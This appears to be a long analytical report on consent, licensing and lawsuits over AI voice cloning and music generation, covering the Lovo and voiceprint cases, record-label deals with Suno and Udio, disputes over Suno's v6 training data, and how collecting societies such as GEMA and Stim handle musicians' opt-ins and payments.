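In 2019 and 2020, the professional voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage accepted jobs through Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, from people who turned out to be employees of Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voice-overs. According to the law firm Fredrikson (2025), the actors allege that Lovo promised to use the recordings only for non-commercial, internal research. Lehrman later heard a podcast partly narrated by a copy of his voice. The actors allege that Lovo was selling clones of their voices to subscribers under other names. Tushnet's *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025) adds that Lovo described its software as the product of "1000s of voices", so other speakers may have similar complaints.

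In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let the voice-over artists Lehrman and Sage proceed with claims against Lovo for breach of contract and violation of the right of publicity, but dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025). Consumer-protection claims also survived. The BBC's *Federal judge says voice-over artists' AI lawsuit can move forward* reported that copyright claims over training data would go forward. Lehrman and Sage were in a far better position than most people in speech datasets because they had a specific promise to rely on and a commercial clone they could recognise.

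Lovo then filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy to liquidate the company, and the judge paused the suit on 28 May 2026, less than three weeks before a hearing on Lovo's latest motion to dismiss. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. Even if the actors win, there may be little money to collect. It is also unclear who would get the recordings and voice models in a liquidation, since they may be among the assets worth selling.

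### The voiceprint suits of 2026

In May 2026 Loevy & Loevy filed nine class actions in Chicago for a group of journalists, podcasters and narrators, including the broadcaster Carol Marin. The defendants are Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Google and its parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs. Meisel (2026), in *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors*, describes the suits as a new use for BIPA, since most earlier cases concerned fingerprints that employers collected with time clocks. In the first voiceprint settlement, in early 2023, Whole Foods paid $300,000 to settle claims by 330 warehouse workers that it had used their voiceprints to verify their identity.

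The new plaintiffs have to show that training a speech generator creates voiceprints. In the case against Google, they cite the company's published research. Like the music generators, Google's model learns from audio converted into number sequences, and Google's researchers wrote that these sequences capture speaker characteristics. The plaintiffs conclude that their voiceprints are now in the model's parameters, and that Google cannot delete them the way it could delete a database entry.

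This argument is strong for the file Google makes when it clones one person's voice, since the file exists to reproduce that voice. It is weaker for model parameters that Google trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech. The claim that the model contains Marin's voiceprint would be much more convincing if someone could make it speak like her without giving it a sample of her voice.

The plaintiffs must also show that the companies used their recordings, but they have no access to the training data. They infer the use from the public availability of their work and from press reports that Google trained on YouTube audio. Apple's lawyers responded that the plaintiffs "allege only that their recordings are available on the internet", as quoted in The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit* (2026). That describes the evidence fairly, but the companies have the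 records that would show whether they used the recordings. Among other remedies, the plaintiffs want the court to make Google name its sources and either destroy or retrain the models.

Google and Meta asked judges in late July to dismiss the voice actors' suits against them, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). In August, the nine suits were before seven judges, and Apple had asked for a single judge to hear them all. The dismissal motions still appear to be pending.

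Two other cases against Meta, both in California, suggest how outcomes could differ. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to end an Illinois woman's voiceprint claims. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that the parties still dispute whether Meta obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her. In September a judge dismissed a separate suit because the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his personal data when he opened an account, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*.

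That reasoning may not help a company that collected speech from people who were not its customers. Google changed YouTube's terms in September 2024 to mention AI, but Loevy & Loevy argue that an uploader cannot consent for the other people in a video. YouTube's later controls on training by third parties have the same limitation, because the uploader sets them. If Dan's friend put the podcast on YouTube, only the friend could allow or refuse that training.

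### Te reo Māori and control by a community

All the laws above give rights to individuals or owners, but Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, manages recordings of the Māori language, te reo, on behalf of a community. In 2018 it ran a campaign in which about 2,500 people read phrases aloud, producing some 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition.

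Te Hiku shares voice recordings under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. As guardian rather than owner of the recordings, it decides who may use them and requires that the benefits return to Māori. Unlike CC0, guardianship lets a community refuse a use that the volunteers did not foresee, even one that would harm no individual speaker.

The licence binds only people who get the data from Te Hiku. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a transcription model trained on about 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, including te reo. Researchers at Te Hiku asked where OpenAI had obtained the Māori recordings and who had given it the right to use them. They also objected that Whisper transcribed te reo badly, which could damage the language's integrity, according to Agnew and colleagues' summary of the complaint. OpenAI's paper gave the number of hours for each language but not the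 individual sources, so Te Hiku could not tell from it whether its own recordings were included or the te reo came from elsewhere online.

Even a full list of sources might not have given Te Hiku a legal remedy. An individual speaker could have a privacy claim and a broadcaster a copyright claim, but neither privacy law nor copyright law gives a community ownership of its language. Te Hiku's control is strongest over recordings it has never put online.

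### Union terms for voice performers

SAG-AFTRA, the US union for screen and voice performers, negotiates consent through contracts. In July 2025, after a strike over AI that had lasted almost a year, its members approved a video game agreement that requires employers to disclose how they intend to use a digital replica of a performer and to obtain consent. Unlike a public licence, this consent is not permanent, because performers can suspend it for new replica material during a strike.

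The union has also made agreements with companies that build synthetic voices. Its January 2024 agreement with Replica Studios limits how long a company can use a voice replica without further payment and consent. To comply, a company has to record which replica it used, in which project and for how long. In October 2024 the union signed an agreement with Ethovox for a model built from the voices of consenting performers, who receive fees for recording sessions and a share of revenue. That agreement covers training, whereas a replica clause may leave open whether the employer can use the same recordings to train a general speech model.

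A performer or the union can ask for records under such a contract, but a member of the public cannot. The contracts cover only the work that performers do under them, so they can exclude jobs like the ones Lehrman and Sage took on Fiverr, as well as old broadcasts that a developer copied from the internet.

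## Licences between record companies and AI developers

When a record company licenses its catalogue to an AI developer, the two companies sign a private contract and issue a press release. Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued Suno and Udio in June 2024 for training on their recordings without permission. Universal and Warner have since settled with Udio, and Warner has also settled with Suno. Each settlement came with a licence, but none of the companies has published its contracts. An artist who wants to know whether a deal covers a particular song has to rely on the press release and on what executives tell reporters.

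### The clauses of a training licence

Any training licence has to cover most of the points below. The last column shows how much the companies have disclosed about the deals they signed between October 2025 and September 2026.

| Clause | What it decides | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Works and rights | Which songs the developer may use, and whether the licence covers recordings, compositions or both | Sometimes the kinds of rights, but no list of songs |
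| Training, output and prompts | Whether the developer may train on the music, what users may do with generated songs, and whether they may ask for a named artist | Broad descriptions |
| Model versions | Whether permission extends to later models, or to models trained on the output | Suno's v6 models, but nothing about their successors |
| Term | How long permission lasts, and what happens to the model afterwards | Nothing |
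| Retirement and deletion | What the developer must do with earlier models and stored copies of music | Suno's commitment to retire its older models |
| Downloads | Whether generated songs may leave the platform | The main rules for Udio and Suno |
| Payment | How much the developer pays, and how the parties calculate it | That money changes hands, but not how much |
| Reporting | Which records of use the developer must send to the label | Nothing |
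| Audit | Whether the label may inspect the developer's records | Nothing |

A label can license its whole catalogue or only part of it. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said that Warner "has basically figured out which music to hand over", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026). A song on a Warner label may therefore be missing from Suno's training data, and only Warner and Suno know which songs are included.

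Universal Music Group (2025) and Warner Music Group (2025) announced that their agreements with Udio cover compositions (music publishing) as well as recordings. However, a publisher often represents only some of a song's writers, and a Warner recording may contain a song whose writers all have other publishers. If Warner's publishing arm represents one of two writers, it may need the other writer's consent to license the song, depending on the country.

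The rules on output decide whether a user can sell a generated song, and Venable lists further training among the other uses that a licence could allow or forbid. A label might want to forbid further training because music it licensed to one developer could influence many other models, whose developers would have no contract with the label. The research model Muse, for example, was trained on songs generated by Suno.

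A streaming service takes songs down when its licence ends, but an AI developer cannot easily remove a catalogue's influence from a trained model without training the model again. The contract could let the developer keep running the model after the licence ends, or require it to withdraw the model and train a replacement, a choice that may matter to the label as much as the price.

Retiring a model can also mean several things. A developer might stop offering the model to customers but keep it on its own servers, or delete the model but keep the audio collected for it. A thorough clause would also cover the captions, number sequences and user data that came out of the old training process.

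Payment can cover past use, future use or both. Universal's agreement with Udio combined a settlement payment with licences that bring in further revenue. Suno shares part of its revenue with its partners, which decide how to distribute it. Brody declined to disclose the financial terms to Axios. *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* put Suno's annual recurring revenue at more than $300 million as of February 2026. Each percentage point of that would be worth about $3 million a year, but the labels' share is not public.

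The labels must then divide the money among their artists. A streaming service can pay for each play because it knows which recording the listener chose, but a generated song comes with no record of the songs that influenced it. A label would need some other rule, such as paying for each track it supplied or in proportion to each artist's ordinary streams. The musicians' union's suit concerns what happens to settlement money after it reaches the labels. Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) reports that the suit names Warner and Universal.

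Reporting and audit clauses would let a label check how a developer uses its recordings and calculates payment. A useful report would list the recordings used, the model versions trained on them, and the revenue that determines the payment. An audit right would let the label's accountants or engineers compare that report with the developer's records. Even if the deals include both, the results would go to the label, not the artist. Universal and Sony, which have no licence with Suno, saw its training data only after they sued.

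### The main deals

| Deal | Announced | Stated scope | What users can do with generated songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal–Udio | October 2025 | Settlement, with licences for recordings and compositions | Stream and share them on the platform, but not download them |
| Warner–Udio | November 2025 | Settlement, with a licence for recordings and compositions | Same platform and limits |
| Klay with the major labels | November 2025 | Licences for a start-up that plans an interactive streaming service | Remix and interact with existing music, in Warner's description |
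| Warner–Suno | November 2025 | Settlement, new licensed models, retirement of the old ones | Download them with a paid account, up to a monthly limit |
| Udio with Merlin and with Kobalt | 2026 | Separate licensing deals | Same platform and limits as Udio's other deals |
| Universal–ElevenLabs | September 2026 | A partnership on an AI music platform | Download rules unclear |

Udio's deals follow a "walled garden" model, in which generated music has to stay on the platform. Udio stopped downloads as soon as it settled with Universal, which caused a user backlash, Newsday reported. Keeping the songs on the platform prevents them from competing with the label's own releases on Spotify. It should also make a withdrawal easier to enforce, because Udio can delete a song from its own servers but not from a user's computer.

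Suno lets paying subscribers take their songs off the platform, and one of its executives has argued for "open studios, not walled gardens". Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with "music industry partners"* (2026) suggests that this policy is why Universal signed with Udio but is still suing Suno. Udio agreed to replace its general song generator with a service for remixing music by participating artists, while Suno wants to offer both. Warner accepted Suno's approach, with a limit on downloads. That limit is the easiest clause for an outsider to test, because anyone with an account can try to save a song.

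Merlin negotiates digital licences for independent labels, and Kobalt is a music publisher. Udio therefore needs both kinds of deal to license an independent song fully, and even then it has permission only if its partners represent every songwriter.

The labels had not sued Klay before they licensed it. ETCentric's *WMG Resolves Litigation with Udio in a Big Week for AI Music* (2025) reports that Klay reached agreements with the major labels in the same week that Warner settled with Udio. Universal's deal with ElevenLabs was announced on 10 September 2026, according to *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform* (Angelo, 2026). Journalists and narrators are suing ElevenLabs, claiming it used their voices without permission. Permission to use Universal's music would not resolve those claims.

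### What an announcement shows

A licence announcement shows that two companies have an agreement, and it may state which parts of the licensor's business it covers. It also shows that developers can buy licences, which labels use as evidence in court. Universal and Sony cite Suno's own deals against its fair use defence. The Next Web's *Sony sued Udio again over 30,000 songs* reports that Sony uses its rivals' deals in the same way in its second suit against Udio.

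The announcement of a licensing deal does not show that the developer's current product uses licensed music. Warner and Suno announced their deal in November 2025, but Suno did not release its first licensed models until 9 September 2026. For more than nine months in between, Suno sold access to models it had trained on unlicensed recordings. In a message to staff that September, Warner's chief executive still described the fan platforms from Udio and Klay as future products, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026).

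Rival companies may not know the terms either. Universal and Sony were trying to obtain details of the Warner–Suno deal in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *UMG Recordings Inc v Suno Inc*.

The announcement of a deal is least informative about individual songs. Suppose the small label releases "Second Ferry" through TuneCore, a distributor that belongs to the French music company Believe. Believe signed a deal with Suno in September 2026 and says that artists who consent to participate will be paid. If the label agrees to take part, Suno may receive the recording, but that would not settle the rights in the composition. GEMA, which manages Ilse's share, won a copyright case against Suno in Munich on 31 July 2026, so GEMA seems unlikely to have licensed v6. That model could have been trained on the song with the label's permission but not the writers', and Ilse could not learn this from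 news of the deal.

### What Suno says about v6

Suno's v6 is the best test so far of what a company means by calling a model licensed. In *Introducing v6*, Suno's chief executive, Shulman (2026), wrote that the company had developed the model with partners including Warner, BMG and Believe. The post doesn't name any catalogues or give the number of songs. Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, calls this a significant gap because the launch depends on the difference between the new licensed models and the disputed older ones. Brody declined to give specifics when Engadget asked how the models worked (*Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner*).

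Brody told Music Business Worldwide that Suno had trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data from its predecessors, with nothing from Universal or Sony. He said Suno had used licensed data, user data and what its team had learned about users' tastes and about building models. Training "from scratch" normally means starting from random parameters instead of a copy of an older model, but a developer can still use the older model in other ways.

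The exclusion of Universal and Sony presumably applies to their recordings. A Warner recording of a song by a Universal songwriter could still be in the data, and neither Brody's statement nor Warner's licence would show whether Suno had permission to use the composition.

The list of partners also overstates what v6 was trained on at launch. Brody told Axios that Suno had trained v6 on licensed Warner music and user data, while music from BMG and Believe was "now being added". Believe had announced its deal the day before. The training data can therefore change while the name v6 stays the same, so a description of that data is reliable only for a particular date.

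"User data" is the least clear of the ingredients. Suno makes two versions of a song for each request and records signals about which one the user prefers. It told Music Business Worldwide that the user data in v6 consists of these preferences, not audio that users uploaded. But songs that an older Suno model generated are not uploads either, so it is still unclear whether Suno trained v6 on them.

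Suno's terms of service would allow it to do so, because users give the company a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to use what they submit and generate, including to improve its models. The licence covers only rights the users hold, so a fan's upload of "Second Ferry" would still be unlicensed. Suno says it screens uploads for unauthorised use.

### What v6 may have inherited

As part of its settlement with Warner, Suno agreed to retire its older models. It has admitted in court that it obtained training audio from YouTube, and it defends the copying as fair use. When an older model disappears from the service, users cannot tell whether Suno has deleted it or still uses it internally. The songs that the older models made, and the records of which ones people preferred, also remain after the models are retired.

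Universal and Sony sued Suno again on 18 September 2026, nine days after the launch of v6. They allege that Suno built v6 by "knowledge distillation", training it to reproduce what its predecessors had learned, and call it "the fruit of the same poisoned tree" (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*, in the German trade magazine MusikWoche). On this account, the value of the labels' recordings passed into the older models, then into the songs those models generated, and then into v6. Schwarzkopp also reports that Shulman said on a podcast that v6 drew on the outputs, experience and user data of earlier versions.

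An old model can influence a new one in several ways, some of which transfer far more information than others. A user's choice between two songs carries at most one bit of information. A million choices would take up 125 kilobytes, about as much as eight seconds of music at a common MP3 quality. If Suno used the choices only to train a scoring model, which then rated songs made by v6, v6 would learn which of its own songs people were likely to enjoy without having to process any songs from its predecessors.

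Many methods of preference training use the songs as well as the choices between them. In one common method, the developer feeds both songs of each pair to the new model and adjusts it to make the preferred song more likely. StepAudio's developers trained on ranked pairs of generated songs in this general way. If Suno did the same with songs from its older models, v6 learned from those songs, even though Suno could fairly describe the data as preferences. Suno could also have trained v6 directly on generated songs, as the Muse researchers did with songs from Suno's V5.

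Full distillation goes further because the new model learns from the old model's predictions as well as its finished songs. Suno has not published its design, but Qwen-Music, for example, turns a four-minute song into 6,000 numbers. Training on the finished song uses only those numbers, while distillation can also use the probabilities that Qwen-Music assigned to 32,768 possible values at every step, about 197 million numbers for the same song. People also use "distillation" loosely for training on outputs alone, so the allegation could describe either process.

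Suno called the claims factually and legally flawed. It said it had trained v6 on licensed content, on interactions that include its community's contributions and preference signals, and on its team's accumulated knowledge (quoted in German in Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Suno wehrt sich medial gegen neue Klage der Majors*). Schwarzkopp reads this as confirmation that Suno used its older models' outputs, and concludes that Suno disputes only whether doing so was illegal.

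That goes further than the quoted statement, which does not mention distillation. "Contributions" could mean generated songs, and Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026) describes them as the community's creations, but the word could also mean lyrics, prompts or edits. Suno has publicly accepted that preferences collected with its older models helped to shape v6, but it has not said clearly whether the generated songs did too.

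### Whether v6 counts as licensed

Suno could accurately say that it trained v6 on licensed music if it meant that all the commercial recordings in the training data came from partners. Most people in the industry would probably understand the phrase this way, and Suno's statements are consistent with it. A stricter definition would require that no unlicensed recording had influenced the model at any stage. Suno does not claim this, and the claim would be hard to defend because Suno used preferences from older models.

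The stricter definition has its own problems. Engineers learned to build better generators by working on the older models, and no licence or deletion clause could remove that experience. Developers also write captions and transcribe lyrics with software that they may have trained on unlicensed recordings. If any such influence disqualified a model, few established developers could offer a licensed one. A more workable rule would bar developers from training on songs generated by unlicensed models or on those models' predictions. A developer could document its compliance by recording the source of each training file and the models it used during development.

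Warner's agreement cannot settle this for the other labels. Warner may have given up its claims over the older models, or allowed Suno to reuse data from them. But those models were trained on many companies' recordings, and Suno cannot easily separate the influence of Warner's recordings on a generated song from that of Universal's.

US copyright law also makes the inheritance claim harder to win. The copyright in a sound recording covers copying of the recorded sounds, not a new recording that imitates them, so a generated song that only resembles a Universal track would not normally infringe it. Universal and Sony would have a stronger argument if the older models had reproduced parts of their recordings and v6 had learned from the results, or if the court treated the chain of training as one use.

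Much of the second suit does not depend on v6, however. According to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), the complaint covers 60,202 recordings that Suno allegedly copied to train its models, many of them allegedly taken from YouTube with tools that bypass its technical protection. At the US maximum of $150,000 per work, damages could reach about $9 billion. Suno could show that v6 contains nothing from its predecessors and still owe damages for copying the recordings. The inheritance claim matters more for whether Suno can keep selling v6, since Universal and Sony also want the court to stop Suno from using their music.

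Udio will face similar questions when its licensed platform launches. Its earlier service also generated songs for many users, and Sony is still suing over the recordings used to train it. Warner and Udio promised models "trained on licensed and authorized music", but it is unclear whether Udio may tune them with songs or user preferences from the old service. To prevent this, a label would need a clause on outputs and user data as well as one on recordings.

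## How individual musicians give or refuse consent

When a label licenses recordings to an AI developer, the label gives consent, and the musicians may have had no say. A broadly worded contract can let the label license a recording for uses nobody foresaw when the performer signed. If Dan signed such a contract for "Second Ferry", the label could license the recording for AI training without asking him. He would still control his share of the composition and, depending on the contract's wording and national law, perhaps his voice and name.

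A few organisations may decide for most recording artists whether their recordings can be used to train AI. In June 2026 Australia's recording industry association, ARIA (2026), said that a developer could license about 80% of the world's recordings through four deals, one with each major label and one with Merlin, which represents independent labels. ARIA was responding to the technology executive Scott Farquhar, who had said that training in Australia would mean signing a deal with every recording artist on earth. ARIA represents labels, and its figure excludes compositions. If the figure is roughly right, licensing at scale is practical partly because nobody has to ask the artists.

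### The June 2026 letter

On 22 June 2026, 31 groups representing artists, songwriters and their managers published a joint letter coordinated by the European Music Managers Alliance (EMMA), *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals* (Music Business Worldwide, *Irving Azoff's Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups*). They say that major labels and publishers are telling artists and songwriters under existing contracts that they will be opted in to AI uses by default, and are making AI clauses a standard condition of signing new contracts. The signatories call on companies to end both practices and to state in each request for consent which rights it covers, what uses it permits, how long permission lasts and how a musician can withdraw it.

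MMF Aotearoa (2026), the New Zealand managers' association, described the notices in stronger terms, saying that some musicians had learned their work was already part of an AI licence. It also said that companies that did ask for consent often asked only about the voice, not about training on the music.

The signatories do not name any companies or quote the notices, so outsiders cannot tell how common default opt-ins are or whether a musician who objected could still opt out. Publishing a few of the notices would help answer both questions.

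### The musicians' union suit

Session players like the drummer on "Second Ferry" have even less control, because they usually work for a fee and have no continuing relationship with the label. Some in the United States and Canada work under a collective agreement, and their union, the American Federation of Musicians, argues that it covers AI training. The union sued on 5 June 2026 in a federal court in New York. The defendants are now Universal Music Group, Inc. and two Warner companies, Warner Records and Atlantic Recording Corp.

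The case depends on a "new use" clause in the Sound Recording Labor Agreement between the union and the labels. As the American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) explains, a label that uses a recording for a purpose outside the agreement must pay the musicians who played on it what they would have earned under the relevant union agreement if they had made the recording for that purpose. The label must also tell the union which recordings are involved, who performed on them, what the new use is and who received the licence.

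The union alleges that training a music generator is a new use, that thousands of the recordings licensed to Suno and Udio fall under the agreement, and that the labels have neither paid the musicians nor identified the recordings. The union has no list to support its claim of "thousands" and relies on press reports and the labels' public statements.

Universal answered that the clause is "a rate-conversion provision, not an open-ended royalty provision", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*. On Universal's reading, the clause applies only when another union agreement already sets a rate for the new use. The two sides are negotiating the next version of the agreement, with AI as a central issue, and Warner accused the union of trying to place "a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales".

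The clause gives Universal's argument some support, because it calculates payment from an existing agreement and there may be none for AI training. The argument is weaker against the union's demand for a list. According to the union, labels must use the reporting form to disclose any permission they give to use a recording, whatever the payment.

The labels moved to dismiss the suit in August, and the union filed its opposition in September. *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026) reported in mid-September that Judge Edgardo Ramos was reviewing the motions. If the case continues, the labels may have to show the union their AI licences and the recordings they handed over, although a court could keep those documents confidential.

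A win would help only musicians whose recordings fall under the union agreement. The small label behind "Second Ferry" has probably never signed the agreement, so the drummer would still have only his session contract to rely on.

### Training and outputs need separate consent

A musician might allow a model to train on a recording but refuse to let users request songs in the musician's name, voice or style. Refusing one use does not prevent the other, because companies can clone a singer's voice without training on the singer's records, and a service can block requests for the singer by name even if its model was trained on those records.

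Udio's planned remix service, reportedly called Starstruck, is an example of consent to outputs, because it will include only artists who have opted in. This kind of consent is unusually easy to check, since anyone with an account should be able to see which artists take part. If Dan's name were missing, fans could not select him, but Udio might still have trained on his recording under a licence from the label.

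Consent to the use of a name is also in dispute. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and other musicians brought a class action accusing Suno of using artists' voiceprints and likenesses without permission. Suno asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that using an artist's name to describe a style is protected speech (Klein, 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*). The judge refused, and The Chicks and 15 other artists have since joined the suit, Houghton (2026) reported on 30 November in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*. No court has decided whether Suno violated anyone's rights.

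### What happens if a musician does nothing

Independent musicians and songwriters may be able to give or refuse consent to AI training through a distributor, a body that represents their label, or a collecting society. What happens if they make no choice depends on the organization.

| Route | Who decides | If that person does nothing | After training | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symphonic, a distributor | The account holder, for the whole account | The music stays out | Licences already issued can continue | Sonilo, a licensee, promises reports on which recordings influenced its output |
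| Believe and TuneCore, for Suno | The artist, according to Believe | The music should stay out | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Merlin | Independent labels | The developer has no permission | Depends on the deal | Merlin asks developers for an auditable record |
| GEMA, Germany | The songwriter, through the membership contract | Silence may count as consent | Existing licences run to the end of their term | Payment principles, on request and with conditions |
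| Stim, Sweden | The songwriter, for each work | GEMA-style licensing does not apply, and no work enters an AI licence | A retrained model needs a new licence | Monthly analyses go to Stim |

### Enrolling through a distributor

Symphonic, which distributes music for independent artists and labels, runs an optional AI licensing programme. Account holders who enrol let Symphonic find and negotiate deals for them, so they agree to take part before knowing which developers will receive their music. Symphonic does not guarantee that a developer will choose a given recording or that the recording will earn anything, and it warns that training may be irreversible.

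The detailed terms, described in Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026), restrict the choice further. Enrolment covers everything in the account, and the account holder cannot freely opt in and out during the distribution agreement. Artists receive 80% of the net revenue that Symphonic collects, with no guaranteed minimum. Dataset licences that Symphonic has already issued can remain in force after the agreement ends.

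On 18 November 2026 Symphonic announced a deal with Sonilo, a start-up that generates music and sound effects for video. Sonilo says it trains on licensed recordings and reports which ones contributed, so that their owners can be paid. The companies have not disclosed the price or how many artists have joined. The deal's terms may also differ from the general programme terms, so an artist would need to see the specific licence.

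Consent for a whole account works well for a singer who releases only their own songs, but badly for a label with ten acts. If one act refused, the label would have to leave out all ten or enrol them all despite the refusal. The account holder may also lack the rights to enrol some tracks. Hypebot warns that artists who use samples, licensed beats or outside collaborators may need further permissions before they can agree to training.

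Believe's offers to its own artists and those of its subsidiary TuneCore appear to be tied to particular products. Its deal with Suno covers training, and Hypebot also reports that the artists can opt in to a Spotify AI remix tool. Agreeing to let listeners remix a song on Spotify would not, by itself, give Suno permission to train on it.

For "Second Ferry", the small label holds the TuneCore account, so the label's owner may be the one who accepts Believe's offer on screen, and Dan might never see it. To show that Dan agreed, the label would need a record from him as well as a ticked box in its account.

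### Merlin's rule for independent labels

Merlin's December 2024 policy requires a "specific and express license, in advance" for any AI training, as quoted in Water & Music's *From policy to practice*. A developer therefore cannot treat a label's silence, or a streaming licence, as permission to train. Merlin also wants developers to keep an auditable record of the music they ingest, which would let someone with access check the files used against the licence.

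These rules protect labels more directly than performers. If a member label agrees to a deal, a singer on that label is in much the same position as a singer on a major label. Merlin's agreement with Udio dates from January 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide, but a performer would have to ask their label whether it includes their recordings.

### GEMA's licence and its membership contract

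GEMA introduced a licence for generative AI in September 2024, which could cover Ilse's part of "Second Ferry" but not the recording. According to GEMA's *Two components*, a provider pays 30% of the net income from its service, including subscription income, with a minimum royalty linked to the amount of music the service generates. People who later use the generated songs, for example as background music, would also pay. The licence applies to services offered in Germany, wherever the developer trained the model.

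GEMA has also refused, on its members' behalf, to allow unlicensed training, as it explains in its answers on the AI lawsuits. Ilse therefore has an opt-out without doing anything. It is less clear what she can do if GEMA wants to license her songs, because the GEMA (2025) membership contract does not mention AI training by name.

If GEMA treated training as a new type of use, it would have to notify Ilse before licensing it, and she would have three months to withdraw the rights in writing. If she missed the notice, GEMA would keep them. GEMA could instead treat training as copying that the contract already covers, and then it might not have to notify her. Any change to the contract that extends GEMA's rights needs members' consent, but a member who does not object in writing within three months of being notified counts as having agreed.

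Under either reading, Ilse could not withhold only "Second Ferry". GEMA members can exclude a type of use or a country, but only for all their works. She could end her membership contract, normally with six months' notice to the end of a calendar year, but licences GEMA had already granted would continue for their full term.

She would also have limited access to the terms. When GEMA agrees payment terms that differ from its published tariffs, a member whose works are involved can ask in writing how the payment works. GEMA can refuse if other members' or third parties' interests outweigh hers. The clause covers the principles behind the payment and does not entitle her to a list of the songs a developer used.

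### Stim's song-by-song approval

Stim, the Swedish society, gives songwriters more control. Its members voted in 2026 to create a separate category of rights for AI. The category has covered every member since 1 June, except those who exclude it. Stim (2026) says that a work can be included in an AI licence only after its creator approves that particular work. If a songwriter does nothing, Stim continues to monitor their rights but does not license their works for AI.

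Stim signed its first AI licence in 2025 with Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make covers and AI-generated songs. According to Stim's account of how it developed the licence, this version includes only works whose writers and publishers agreed when Stim asked them individually. It also includes recordings from a selected catalogue, so the developer gets the rights to both the works and the recordings in one contract.

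Extending this to a song like "Second Ferry" would be slow. According to Stim's *What should I do if I want my music to be included*, a member who wants to take part needs agreement from all co-authors and from the owner of the recording. If Ilse belonged to Stim, she, Dan and the label would all have to agree before the song could be included.

Teosto, the Finnish society, has a looser rule for co-writers. It can license the share it administers even if another writer has withdrawn AI rights, but it cannot license that writer's share, which the developer would need to clear elsewhere. A Teosto member must give separate consent before the society includes their works in generative AI deals. Members who do nothing earn no royalties from those deals, but Teosto still reserves their rights against text and data mining.

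Stim requires a new licence whenever a developer retrains the model or trains it further, according to its summary of the licence. A songwriter who withdraws a work before the next version is trained could therefore have it left out of that version, although the existing model would keep whatever it had learned.

### Arguments for and against collective licensing

Most songs are worth too little to a developer to justify a separate negotiation. A society can offer thousands of them in one contract and afford lawyers and technical staff to check the results. It also has more bargaining power than a single songwriter. GEMA could sue Suno over its members' songs, a case Ilse would have struggled to pay for herself. In *Why should I, as a songwriter, allow my works to be included*, the society Stim adds that working licences show lawmakers that developers can pay for music.

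Under extended collective licensing, the law lets a society's licence also cover works by non-members, who can usually opt out. This could cover Dan's work, though he belongs to no society and a developer might never find him. *ECL as a solution for training of AI* (2024), a presentation at Queen Mary University of London, notes that without it there is often no licence and no payment. It also calls the relationship between this opt-out and the opt-outs in EU copyright exceptions complicated.

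The main objection is that the advantages come from making individual refusal hard. A society can offer a large catalogue if it includes members by default, but some will not have read the notice, and others will dislike the deal but stay because leaving would affect all their songs. GEMA's contract has this problem if it applies to AI training in the way described above. Stim avoids it by asking members about every work, but its catalogue is smaller as a result, and members who never respond get no AI income.

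Stim's approach gives much better evidence of consent, because a developer or auditor could in principle check a dated approval for each song. It is too early to say whether enough songwriters will give their approval to make the licence attractive to developers.

### How the money could reach a musician

Suppose a developer has a net income of 1,000,000 and pays 30% of it, or 300,000, for the use of 100,000 tracks. If the money is divided equally, each track gets 3. If it is divided by attribution score, which estimates how much each track influenced the generated songs, a track with 0.1% of the total score gets 300, and a track with 0.0001%, a tenth of the average, gets 0.30.

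Stim uses both formulas. According to its answer on how compensation reaches creators, it divides training money equally among the licensed works and money from generated songs by attribution. If the attribution results are unreliable, it instead bases payment on how the developer used the works in training. If each pool received half of the 300,000, the track with a score of 0.1% would get 1.50 for training and 150 for outputs.

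A musician who wants to check the equal share needs the developer's net income, the costs it deducted to reach that figure, the percentage it owes and the number of tracks in the pool. If the developer deducted another 100,000 in costs, each track would get 2.70, and if the pool grew to 150,000 tracks, each would get 2. The musician also needs confirmation that the pool includes the track and doesn't count any other recording twice.

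To check the payment of 300, the musician would need the same financial figures, except the number of tracks, plus the track's score and an explanation of how the attribution company calculated it. The explanation would need to cover which generated songs the company analysed, whether popular ones counted for more, and whether all the scores add up to 100%. If the score fell from 0.1% to 0.05% the next month, the payment would fall to 150, and without those details the musician could not tell whether users had requested different music or the company had changed its method. The result also depends on how accurately the scores measure influence, which is a separate technical question.

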